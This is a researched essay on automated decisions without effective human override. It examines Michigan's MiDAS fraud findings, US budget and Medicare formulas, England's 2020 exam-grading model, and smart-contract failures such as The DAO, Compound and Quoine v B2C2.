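CSG suggested that the software propose a decision for an examiner to review, and that an examiner who disagreed should need a manager's approval. Disagreeing with the software would therefore have taken more effort than agreeing with it. The agency went further than CSG suggested and let the software decide many cases alone, so no examiner judged whether the claimants in those cases had meant to deceive anyone.

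Automatic adjudication, as the court describes it, had five stages:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with a claimant's eligibility and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days for people who had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 days for those who used paper.
3. If no reply arrived in time, it entered a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even when the claimant said that the false information was unintentional.
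4. It issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of up to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it issued a demand letter. Seizure of tax refunds came next for those who did not pay, and then deductions from wages.

Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS was not programmed to assess. It usually made its findings at night. In one claimant's file, the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, appeared beside each change from "pending" to "closed". The changes took several seconds and occurred between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless said that a human examiner had made the findings.

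Michigan also averaged wages, a practice it called income spreading. In one notice, the agency stated that a claimant had earned exactly $733.45 in every week of a 13-week period and had been overpaid $362 each week. The overpayments totaled $4,706, and the agency added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. She later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during bankruptcy proceedings, so her case shows how the agency did the calculation but does not establish that she was innocent.

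The notices were defective. Claimants received two different documents with the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought they had acted deliberately. The agency posted many notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, or mailed them to old addresses. The new questionnaire, unlike the old one, did not warn that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding.

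A claimant who protested on time could still lose money before anyone considered his protest. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested within the deadline. The agency took his tax refund the following June, while the protest was unresolved, and did not declare its findings void until September. It later returned the money.

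Judges who heard appeals were among the first to see how weak the findings were. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that they upheld the agency in 8% of fraud cases, compared with 21% of other cases. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the 8% rate can't be applied to all findings, but it was low enough to justify an immediate check. Appeals were also slow to expose the problem. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and claimants who never saw a notice did not appeal.

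The state had financial reasons to leave the system running. Kohl, a law professor who represented claimants, reports in *Automated Stategraft* that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, and that the state had laid off many of the staff whose work the software took over. Kohl argues that the state knew what MiDAS was doing and did nothing to stop it. The agency switched off automatic fraud adjudication in August 2015, after 22 months.

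Redress took much longer. In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit and halted collection while it reviewed old cases, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Associated Press, *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases*, 2017). The agency refunded $20.8 million. Bauserman filed a class action in 2015, which established in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. But an earlier ruling had restricted the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*). Carr reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

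Others got less. In a separate federal case, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Justia, 2023), the appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors were not liable because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Kohl writes that the agency kept taking wages and tax refunds from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it treated the findings against them as final.

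### What the 93% error rate describes

The Associated Press (2017) reported that MiDAS had an error rate of 93% in the roughly 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone and the agency had reviewed in 2016. Other accounts often use the figure less precisely. Kohl applies it to more than 60,000 fraud findings, and Hector, in *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, mentions it alongside a total of more than 50,000.

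The agency then turned to cases that the software had started but that also involved staff. It counted about 30,000 of these in January 2017 and about 28,000 in May. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) announced that the agency had reviewed roughly half and reversed 47.5%. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), published that August, gave the final figures for all unappealed findings.

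| Review | How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Between the interim and final figures, the computer-only group almost doubled and the other group shrank. The agency did not explain the change when it announced the results. The final figures cover more cases, so 85% is a better estimate than 93% of the reversal rate for computer-only findings. Across both groups, the agency reversed about 70% of findings.

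In most of the reversals in the final review, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so they might still have owed money. In the interim review, 72% of reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to provide. Some of these claimants may have committed fraud, but reversing the findings was still right because the agency lacked the evidence to punish them.

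In the final figures, the error rate was 85% for fraud findings made without staff involvement and still 44% for those made with it. It is unclear how much of this difference was due to the investigators, because the agency did not assign cases at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. They may therefore have contained fewer people whom the agency had deemed fraudulent just for not replying, and those findings were especially weak.

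Staff involvement could also make very little difference. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that employees applied the same decision rules as the software, which required a fraud finding when a claimant failed to answer. Employees who followed those rules had no effective right to override the software. To measure what human judgement added, the agency would have had to randomly assign similar cases either to the software or to examiners who were free to disagree with it.

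More than a fifth of the interim reversals were based on information the agency didn't have when it made the original decision. In 15% of the reversals, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, it considered information that had arrived after the decision.

### The reversed burden of proof

Normally, a creditor has to prove that a debt exists, and an accuser has to prove fraud. Both agencies reversed that burden. A discrepancy was enough for the software to start a case, and the recipient then had to disprove the agency's inference. Recipients could need payslips from a former employer to answer a notice that cost the agency almost nothing to send.

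Silence is weak evidence of fraud when many honest people have reasons not to reply. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 flagged claimants have committed fraud and 60% of them ignore the questionnaire, while 50% of the 800 honest claimants also fail to answer, often because they never saw it. Then 120 fraudulent and 400 honest claimants are silent. An agency that treats silence as proof of fraud would be right in 120 of 520 cases, or 23%, which is little better than the 20% it would get by accusing everyone it flagged. These numbers are invented, but unread accounts and old addresses would have weakened silence as evidence in Michigan too.

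The revenue motive made the reversed burden of proof more dangerous. A false debt looked like a saving until someone successfully challenged it, and a false fraud finding also brought in a penalty. Most of the immediate cost of an error fell on the recipient. An Australian official who wanted to pause Robodebt would have had to give up savings the government had already promised in its budget, which made an override costly even without a formal ban.

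Both agencies also had a weak case for binding themselves as a way to change people's behaviour. Much of the money in question was from past years, and no new commitment could change how people had reported their earnings then. Accurate reporting also offered little protection from Robodebt, which could issue the same false debt to someone who had reported every dollar correctly. A rule that punished fraud reliably might have encouraged accurate reporting in future.

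### Was the rule at fault, or automation?

Defenders of automation can reply that both agencies used bad rules, which do harm whoever applies them. Good evidence supports this. The Australian court's 2021 declaration concerned debts that rested solely on averaged tax data, whether or not a computer had done the averaging. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists a "manual intervention" programme among the scheme's versions. In Michigan, 44% of the findings with staff involvement failed on review, and averaging caused most of the reversals in the interim sample. Adding a clerk would have corrected few individual verdicts unless the clerk could also reject the formula's result.

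The reply is weaker if it treats unlawfulness as the only problem. If Australia had changed the law in 2015, as its lawyers advised, the debts might have been legal. But averaging would still have misstated the fortnightly income of the woman in the example, who earned nothing while she was on benefits.

Automation also affected which rules the agencies chose. Australia's software had tax records covering long periods, while proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight was often in payslips or an employer's files. Averaging let the software produce a verdict without that proof. In Michigan, the agency designed its new questionnaire to produce yes-or-no answers that MiDAS could process, although the legal question was what the claimant had intended. Both agencies created a bad rule by replacing a question that needed an inquiry with one that a computer could answer.

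Software then applied those rules at a scale staff could hardly have matched. Kohl notes that MiDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the previous two decades. Michigan's examiners had also limited fraud findings. Their reluctance may have let some real fraud go unpunished, as CSG feared, but it meant that someone had to be convinced of an accusation before it took effect.

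Automation made the errors easier to correct once the agencies accepted that they were wrong. Because the software had repeated the same mistake, Australia could cancel every debt that involved averaging, instead of waiting for each recipient to appeal. Scattered misjudgements by hundreds of officers would have been harder to find and undo. Because the mistake was so uniform, the agencies could also have found it by checking a random sample of verdicts against payslips before they collected any money.

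## Why did governments abandon formulas they had promised to obey?

Governments abandoned these formulas because the politicians who had adopted them could also drop them, and did so once obeying became politically harder than dropping them. Robodebt and MiDAS bound claimants, who had no say in the rules, whereas the US Congress wrote two formulas to restrain itself, one for the federal deficit and one for doctors' pay. British ministers promised exam grades in line with those of earlier years and left the calculation to a statistical model. Congress kept the deficit formula for five years and the pay formula for 18. Ministers dropped the grading model four days after the first results came out.

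### Automatic cuts to the US budget

In 1985 the US federal deficit reached $212 billion, or 5.1% of GDP, and Congress could not agree on enough tax rises or spending cuts to close it. That December it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum deficit for each year and lowered it to zero by fiscal 1991. Missing a target would trigger automatic spending cuts, known as a sequester. Senator Phil Gramm later testified that the aim was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action", never to trigger the cuts.

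The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) sets out the original procedure:

1. In August, the president's budget office (OMB) and Congress's (CBO) each forecast the deficit for the fiscal year starting on 1 October. They averaged any differences in a joint report.
2. If the forecast exceeded the target by more than a permitted margin, $10 billion in most years, they calculated the cut to each account that would remove the whole excess.
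3. The Comptroller General, who ran Congress's audit office, reviewed their work and sent his own figures to the president by 25 August.
4. On 1 September the president ordered the cuts in those figures, and he could not alter any of them.
5. Congress then had a few weeks to pass savings of its own. After a final update for new laws, the order became permanent on 15 October.

Half the cuts came from defence and half from other spending, at a uniform percentage within each half. Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and many other programmes were exempt, so cuts to the rest had to be larger. The Act also let Congress suspend the targets in a war or a recession.

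One congressman sued within hours of the signing of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, and the Supreme Court struck down its trigger for automatic spending cuts the following July in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The Act had the Comptroller General calculate the cuts. Only Congress could begin his removal, and the Constitution does not let Congress control an official who carries out the laws. The Act's defenders argued that his duties were "ministerial and mechanical". The Court disagreed because he had to interpret the Act and exercise judgement about the facts that determined the cuts. A deficit forecast depends on assumptions about economic growth and other matters, so whoever made it had some power over a supposedly automatic outcome. The Court did not rule on whether Congress could delegate such decisions at all.

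Congress had prepared a fallback, under which the cuts would take effect only if both houses voted for them and the president signed. This removed most of the threat, because Congress could now prevent the cuts by doing nothing, whereas the original procedure had required it to act.

### Moving the targets and the money

In 1987 Congress restored the automatic trigger and gave the final calculation to the director of OMB, who worked for the president. It also relaxed the targets and postponed a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. Lutz and Follette (2012), in *Fiscal Rules, What Does the American Experience Tell Us?*, compare both sets of targets with the actual deficits, in billions of dollars:

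| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | – | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255 |

The government could miss a Gramm-Rudman deficit target by more than $100 billion without breaking the law, because the law tested a forecast rather than the outcome. Optimistic assumptions could satisfy the test, and nobody repeated it after 15 October. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law* (1989) describes how politicians took advantage of this. The Pentagon moved a payday from 1 October 1989 to 29 September, and the government paid farm subsidies early. These changes moved $4 billion from the 1990 deficit to the 1989 deficit, which had already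 passed its test. Congress also arranged to spend up to $20 billion on rescuing savings banks before the 1989 fiscal year ended, and had a separate agency borrow another $30 billion off the books. Senator Ernest Hollings, one of the law's sponsors, complained that "we're using it as a shield to hide behind".

The automatic cuts did sometimes take effect. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, counts three such cuts under the deficit targets. The first saved its full $11.7 billion in 1986. A budget agreement replaced the second, worth $20 billion, after two months. Congress reduced the third from $16.1 billion to about $4.6 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times, most agencies had ignored the provisional version of the third order because they expected Congress to undo any damage.

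By October 1990, OMB was forecasting a deficit of $147.3 billion for fiscal 1991, when the target was $64 billion. The law therefore required cuts of 34.7% in defence programmes and 31.6% in others. President George H. W. Bush gave up his pledge of "no new taxes" and agreed with congressional leaders on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. The new law replaced fixed deficit targets with limits on Congress's decisions, so a recession alone could no longer trigger spending cuts. It capped annual spending and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits.

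### Medicare's formula for doctors' pay

Congress created the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) in 1997 to control what Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, spent on doctors. The formula set a spending target that grew roughly in line with the economy. Fees rose by a preset method when spending stayed within the target, but if spending exceeded it, the formula cut every doctor's fees in later years until Medicare had recovered the excess. A doctor who ordered fewer tests took the same percentage cut as one who ordered more, so the formula gave individual doctors little reason to economise.

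Medicare's spending on physicians first exceeded the formula's target in 2002, and Medicare cut their fees by 4.8%. Congress never allowed another cut to last. Between 2003 and April 2014 it passed 17 laws that overrode the formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). Some of these "doc fixes" lasted only a month, and Congress needed five to cover 2010. Three times that year, it let one expire before passing the next. Medicare must hold electronic claims for about two weeks before paying them, and this delay hid the first two lapses. After the third, Congress raised the fees retroactively.

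Postponing a cut made the next one larger. The original law limited a yearly reduction to 7%, but from 2006 each override required Medicare to calculate the next fee as if the override had never happened. In a simplified case where the formula orders a 5% cut every year and Congress freezes fees for four years, the fee in the fifth year must fall to 0.95⁵ of its current level, a cut of about 23%. The actual cut due in January 2012 was 27.4%.

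Ending the formula also looked expensive. CBO had to assume that current law would take effect, so it counted the scheduled cuts as savings even though Congress kept cancelling them. In July 2012 it estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion. By February 2013 it had lowered the estimate to $138 billion, mainly because Medicare had spent less on doctors than expected. Committees in both houses approved repeal bills later that year but still disagreed about how to pay for repeal.

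Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) formula required a 21% cut in physician payments on 1 April 2015. Congress let the date pass, then reversed the cut and repealed the formula in a law that President Obama signed on 16 April. *Medicare reform legislation repeals SGR, consolidates incentive programs* (Appold, 2015) puts the cost of the law at $214 billion. Graham (2015), a critic of the law, noted that Congress had not offset $141 billion of that spending.

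### England's exam grades in 2020

When the UK government cancelled exams in March 2020 because of Covid-19, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised each student in England the grade they would most likely have achieved. Days later he added that the overall distribution of grades would be similar to that of other years. The two promises were hard to keep together because some students do worse than expected in any exam, and nobody can predict which ones.

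The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that the model then predicted the distribution of grades for each school from its past results in the subject, adjusting for changes in students' earlier attainment. The ranking determined who received which grade. If the model predicted that 10% of a class of 20 would earn an A*, the top grade, only the two highest-ranked students would get one, even if the teacher had predicted five.

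A school's past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' predictions in small groups, generally those with fewer than 15 students. Teachers tended to be optimistic, and many told Ofqual that they had predicted how students would do on a "good day". Students in small classes were therefore more likely to keep a generous prediction, and some A-level subjects with many such classes had much higher results than usual.

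Ofqual had a reasonable case for adjusting teachers' predictions. Using them unchanged would have raised the share of A-level grades at A* from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and students with cautious teachers would have lost out to those with generous ones. But the model lowered nearly 40% of A-level results, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's prediction, but one A-level grade can decide a university place. The model's accuracy was also uncertain. In tests on 2019 data, it placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, which allowed larger errors for up to a tenth of students in those subjects.

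Scotland abandoned its own standardised grades on 11 August, two days before England published its A-level results. On 15 August Williamson insisted on "No U-turn, no change". The same day, Ofqual published guidance on using mock exams in appeals and withdrew it within hours. On 17 August the government gave way, and students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Education Business' *Williamson says many mistakes made over school closures* reports that Williamson later told the UK's Covid inquiry the algorithm was "quite clearly wrong". One drawback of the reversal was that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average than results in earlier years, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*.

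### What decided the reversals

The students' losses were unusually visible. Hundreds of thousands of people received their results on the same morning, and each could compare the result with a teacher's opinion. Robodebt's victims received their notices one at a time, and the scheme lasted four years even though it harmed some of them more than the grades harmed the students. Visibility explains the American cases less well. Doctors were organised and complained about every scheduled cut, yet the SGR survived for 13 years after the first cut.

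How easy the alternative was explains the timing better. Ofqual already held a teacher's grade for every student, and awarding it required no new tax or spending cut. Inflated grades harmed people who were harder to identify, such as students in other years whose grades were now worth less by comparison. For the SGR, the cheapest option was another postponement. *The Sustainable Growth Rate* (March 2015), published by CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, put the cost of a patch for the rest of that year at $12 billion and a permanent freeze at $140 billion. Members of Congress could satisfy doctors with the patch and leave the larger cost to their successors.

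Replacing Gramm-Rudman-Hollings was harder for politicians because it meant raising taxes. They first tried the easier options of changing the targets and the accounts, and gave up the formula only when it required cuts of about a third. How concentrated the harm was also mattered. In 1989, when the threatened cuts were around 5%, some leading politicians in both parties were willing to let them stand.

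Both American formulas also became harder to obey each time Congress avoided them. The deficit targets kept falling while the deficit did not, and doctors' fees moved further above the level the formula prescribed. A modest cut that Congress might have tolerated grew into one that hardly anyone believed it would allow. Overriding the formulas was easy from the start, since a simple majority could change either law, but the expected harm from obeying them kept rising.

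### Did the formulas discipline bargaining first?

A formula that legislators eventually drop may still restrain them while it lasts. Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, explains how this could happen even when a majority can repeal the formula. Suppose every member of Congress wants a low deficit but also wants money for her own projects. Without an overall limit, she has little reason to hold back, because the others will spend anyway. With one, more money for her projects means less for someone else's, so the members' demands tend to cancel out. Most members may prefer that result and so keep the rule.

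In *The influence of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act on federal budgetary outcomes, 1986-1989* (1992), Hahm, Kamlet and colleagues estimate that the Act had reduced spending by $59 billion by fiscal 1989. They found restraint in programmes subject to the automatic cuts, while exempt programmes, if anything, grew faster. Auerbach found that spending followed the Act's incentives. While it was in force, changes in non-defence spending closely tracked the previous year's budget balance, which they had not done in the preceding decade, and Congress concentrated its savings in the year that the Act would test. However, his spending comparison has only four yearly observations from the period, and he cites an estimate that about half the deficit reduction came from one-time measures such as selling assets.

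Lutz and Follette are more sceptical, arguing that growing concern about deficits may have produced both the Act and the restraint that followed. They note that Congress had already raised taxes and cut benefits before 1985. General concern about deficits is a weaker explanation for the difference between exempt and non-exempt programmes, but Congress may have exempted the programmes it already intended to protect, so the comparison does not show whether the Act caused the restraint. Lutz and Follette do allow that missing the 1990 target may have led to that year's budget agreement, in which case the Act's last threat had more effect than its earlier ones.

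The evidence for the SGR is somewhat stronger because Congress repeatedly found savings to pay for overriding it. CRFB calculates that Congress offset 98% of the cost of its overrides from 2004 onward, often with changes to Medicare that experts had recommended for years. Some of these savings were due only a decade later, and Congress might have adopted others anyway. Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR* notes that fees also grew more slowly than doctors' costs. The formula failed to set doctors' pay but gave Congress a recurring deadline for finding savings. Ofqual's model had no comparable benefit. Teachers had already submitted their grades, and since students kept the higher of the two results, the final grades were at least as generous as they would have been without the model.

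American states offer some evidence that rules work better when legislators cannot easily repeal them. Many state balanced-budget rules are in constitutions, which a legislature cannot change by an ordinary vote. Lutz and Follette found that these state rules significantly affected budgets, but found no evidence that the federal ones did. But local governments in states with less debt tended to borrow more, which offset part of the restraint.

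## What happens when software carries out a verdict that nobody can stop?

When unstoppable software reaches a harmful wrong verdict, people either bear the loss or find a way around the program, which is usually slower and more disruptive than an override. Congress could drop its formulas by an ordinary vote, but the makers of many smart contracts tried to ensure that nobody could override the code.

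### Why anyone wanted software without an override

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, each checking the others' entries. Suppose a contract collects money for a film until 1 June, then pays the film-maker if the total has reached $100,000 and refunds everyone otherwise. Every computer in the network runs the program and records the same result. Neither the film-maker nor the programmer can redirect the money unless the code gives them that power.

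Contributors therefore don't need to trust the film-maker, a bank or a court. Someone who holds an override can take a bribe, give in to a threat or obey a government order, but without an override there is nobody to pressure. Schelling's house buyer wanted an agent of this kind, and proposals for AI systems to enforce irrevocable agreements have the same appeal. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, add that an override may lower a system's value even if nobody ever uses it, because users know it is there. The drawback of having no override is that nobody can stop the program when its programmers have made a mistake.

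### The DAO: changing the ledger instead of the contract

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and would vote on which projects to fund. Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws* reports that the fund raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, between 30 April and 28 May 2016. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

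Investors could leave by moving their share into a new fund, known as a child DAO. The program paid out an investor's ether before reducing her balance. The recipient could be a program that responded to each payment by requesting another. Since the balance had not changed, The DAO paid again. A recipient entitled to 100 ether could collect that sum many times before the program recorded the first withdrawal.

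On 17 June an attacker began to exploit this flaw and soon moved 3.6 million ether, 30% of the total, into a child DAO. Nobody could reverse the payments. But the rules of a child DAO stopped the attacker from withdrawing the ether for at least 27 days, and Ethereum's users spent that time arguing over what to do. Developers first proposed that the network reject any transaction involving the ether. They dropped the idea when researchers found it would let anyone clog the network cheaply. The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's own rules that would move the ether to an address from which investors could reclaim it.

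Supporters of the fork argued that no investor had meant to agree to this outcome, and that it was dangerous to let a thief keep such a large share of the currency. Opponents replied that investors had accepted the code as the contract. They also warned that once the community reversed one transaction, other victims and governments would demand more reversals, and that only a project as large as The DAO could expect such a rescue.

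In an online poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87% of the vote favored the fork, but the votes represented only about 5.5% of all ether. The poll was not binding, and the decision rested with the people who ran Ethereum's software. The most widely used version adopted the fork unless its operator opted out. The fork took effect on 20 July. According to LexBlog, token holders who adopted it could exchange their tokens for ether and avoid any loss. Some users rejected the fork and kept the original chain going under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether.

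The DAO's code never gained a way to be stopped, but the people who maintained the ledger overrode it by agreeing to change the record of who owned what. Even an immutable contract therefore holds only while those people accept its results. The override took a month of argument and permanently split the network, and that experience has deterred later attempts. In a 2018 poll, ether holders voted against restoring about 500,000 ether that a user had accidentally frozen, and the owners never got it back.

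### Compound: a delay that protected the bug

Compound is a lending service that runs on smart contracts. It rewards its users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code. On 29 September 2021, an update called Proposal 62 took effect. It was meant to change how Compound divided rewards between lenders and borrowers, but it contained a bug. Within hours, some users had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*.

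In a tweet quoted by NewsBTC, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, announced that there were "no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution". His company had given up its control and required every change to pass a review, a vote and a final waiting period. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that this process was supposed to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, but it also meant any repair would take at least seven days.

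The repair took nine days. One proposal would have switched off the rewards temporarily, but Compound cancelled it on 6 October in favour of Proposal 64, which fixed the bug without disrupting other companies' software that claimed COMP automatically. Compound reported that holders cast more than a million votes for Proposal 64 and none against, but everyone still had to wait until 8 October for it to take effect.

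Meanwhile, somebody triggered a routine transfer that refilled the faulty contract from Compound's reserve, raising the total at risk from at most 280,000 COMP to about 490,000. By 3 October users had taken 354,000 COMP, worth more than $110 million, and returned 117,000 of it, according to CoinMarketCap. Customers' deposits were safe, but the loss fell on the reserve and therefore on COMP holders as a group.

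Compound applied the same delay to installing new code and to switching off rewards. Delaying installation is sensible, because new code could be used to steal funds. Switching off a reward for a week does not take anyone's funds, and the power to do so immediately would have prevented most of the loss without making malicious code any easier to install.

### Quoine v B2C2: a reversal that broke the contract

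Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Its terms told customers that once the platform had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces how a software failure in April 2017 tested that promise:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to its own trading program, which was responsible for about 98% of the market-making (the steady supply of offers to buy and sell) on the platform. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
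2. By 19 April few orders were left. Using prices from this thin market, the platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
3. The best price came from a trading firm called B2C2. Its software normally based its prices on other traders' orders, but its designer had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders to use.
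4. The two systems made 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,090 bitcoin for ether that was normally worth about 12.

Quoine's chief technology officer discovered the trades the next day. He considered the prices highly abnormal and, with strong encouragement from one of the two customers, cancelled the trades and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued. Quoine had no right to override the trades, although it could do so easily. Uber's safety driver had a formal right to override but little practical chance to use it.

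The court ruled by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract, because the promise of irreversibility bound the platform as well as its customers. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website, which warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had never properly told customers that this was a new term. The judges added that the statement would not have helped Quoine, because it covered only prices that the system had miscalculated, and B2C2's software had produced exactly the price its designer had chosen.

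Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake. Courts can cancel a contract if one side knew that the other was mistaken about its terms, but no human knew about these trades when they happened. The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer had known from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. He had added the fallback price mainly to keep the software running, and had not believed that only a mistaken trader would accept it. The judges saw no reason to let the parties reconsider the deal, since they had chosen "not to bargain for a right to review" it.

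The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He answered the objection that Quoine could have written a better contract by noting that the same could be said of many situations in which courts grant relief, including misrepresentation and duress.

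His approach would have prevented a windfall, but it is harder to apply once the proceeds have passed to others. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although nobody argued in court that those sales ruled out a reversal. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty and encourages platforms to write an escape clause in advance. The majority's decision also made Quoine liable for damages, which the court left for a later hearing.

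### The flash crash: a right to cancel that already existed

American stock exchanges had prepared for trades like these. In October 2009 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2009), approved common rules for cancelling trades at prices so far from the market that they were "clearly erroneous". In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. Some trades took place at a penny and others at $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades had matched "stub quotes", extreme prices that dealers posted only because they had a duty to quote something and that, like B2C2's fallback, were never expected to be accepted.

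Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports that the exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities after the market closed. The rules allowed them to cancel trades and, when an event affected five or more securities, to choose any threshold of at least 10% from the reference price. The exchanges settled on 60% after the trades had taken place, through a process that the SEC (2010) criticised as unclear to traders. An investor who had sold at 61% below the reference price got her shares back, while one who had sold at 59% below it bore the loss.

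Cancelling trades also harmed some people. A trader who had bought shares cheaply and sold the same number elsewhere as a hedge could have the purchase cancelled and still owe the shares. Four commenters on the rules wanted exchanges to correct the price rather than cancel the trade.

In September 2010 the SEC approved fixed thresholds for most situations, including 30% for events involving at least 20 securities, and removed "extraordinary market conditions" as a reason to depart from them. Two years later it approved a mechanism that prevents trades outside a set price band, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012).

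The fastest intervention of the day was an automatic safeguard. It paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price then rebounded, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the pause helped. No human supervisor could have assessed the market and called a halt so quickly.

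### Who could stop it, how fast and at whose expense

| Case | Who stopped or reversed it | Time taken | Rule | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO | People running Ethereum's software | 33 days | None set in advance | The attacker, and users through a split network |
| Compound | COMP holders | 9 days | Vote with a mandatory delay | COMP holders, through the reserve |
| Quoine | The platform | 1 day | None; the contract ruled it out | Quoine, through damages |
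| Flash crash | Stock exchanges | Same day | Right to cancel, with a flexible threshold | Buyers who lost their trades, and sellers just short of 60% |

The slowest response recovered the most money from an attack because people acted before the money was out of reach. The DAO delayed the payout, so a month was enough time to recover the money. Compound's waiting period delayed the repair, while users could take their tokens immediately. An institution that wants both caution and a chance to correct errors should therefore delay large or unusual payments but allow people to stop them immediately.

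Quoine and the stock exchanges cancelled much the same kind of trade. Quoine acted quickly and had a sympathetic case, but it lost in court because it had promised never to cancel trades. The exchanges handled their decision badly, but traders had known beforehand that their trades could be cancelled.

### Emergency powers in 2025 and 2026

Many developers now build in the overrides that The DAO lacked. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchain networks in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the power with minor changes. Individual services on those networks often have their own pause functions.

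The developers of Balancer, a trading service, gave its pools of funds a pause function that expired after a fixed period, whether or not there was evidence by then that the code was safe. They intended the pools to become immutable eventually. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools and contained the loss. The pause function had expired in older pools, so nobody could pause them, and the attack succeeded.

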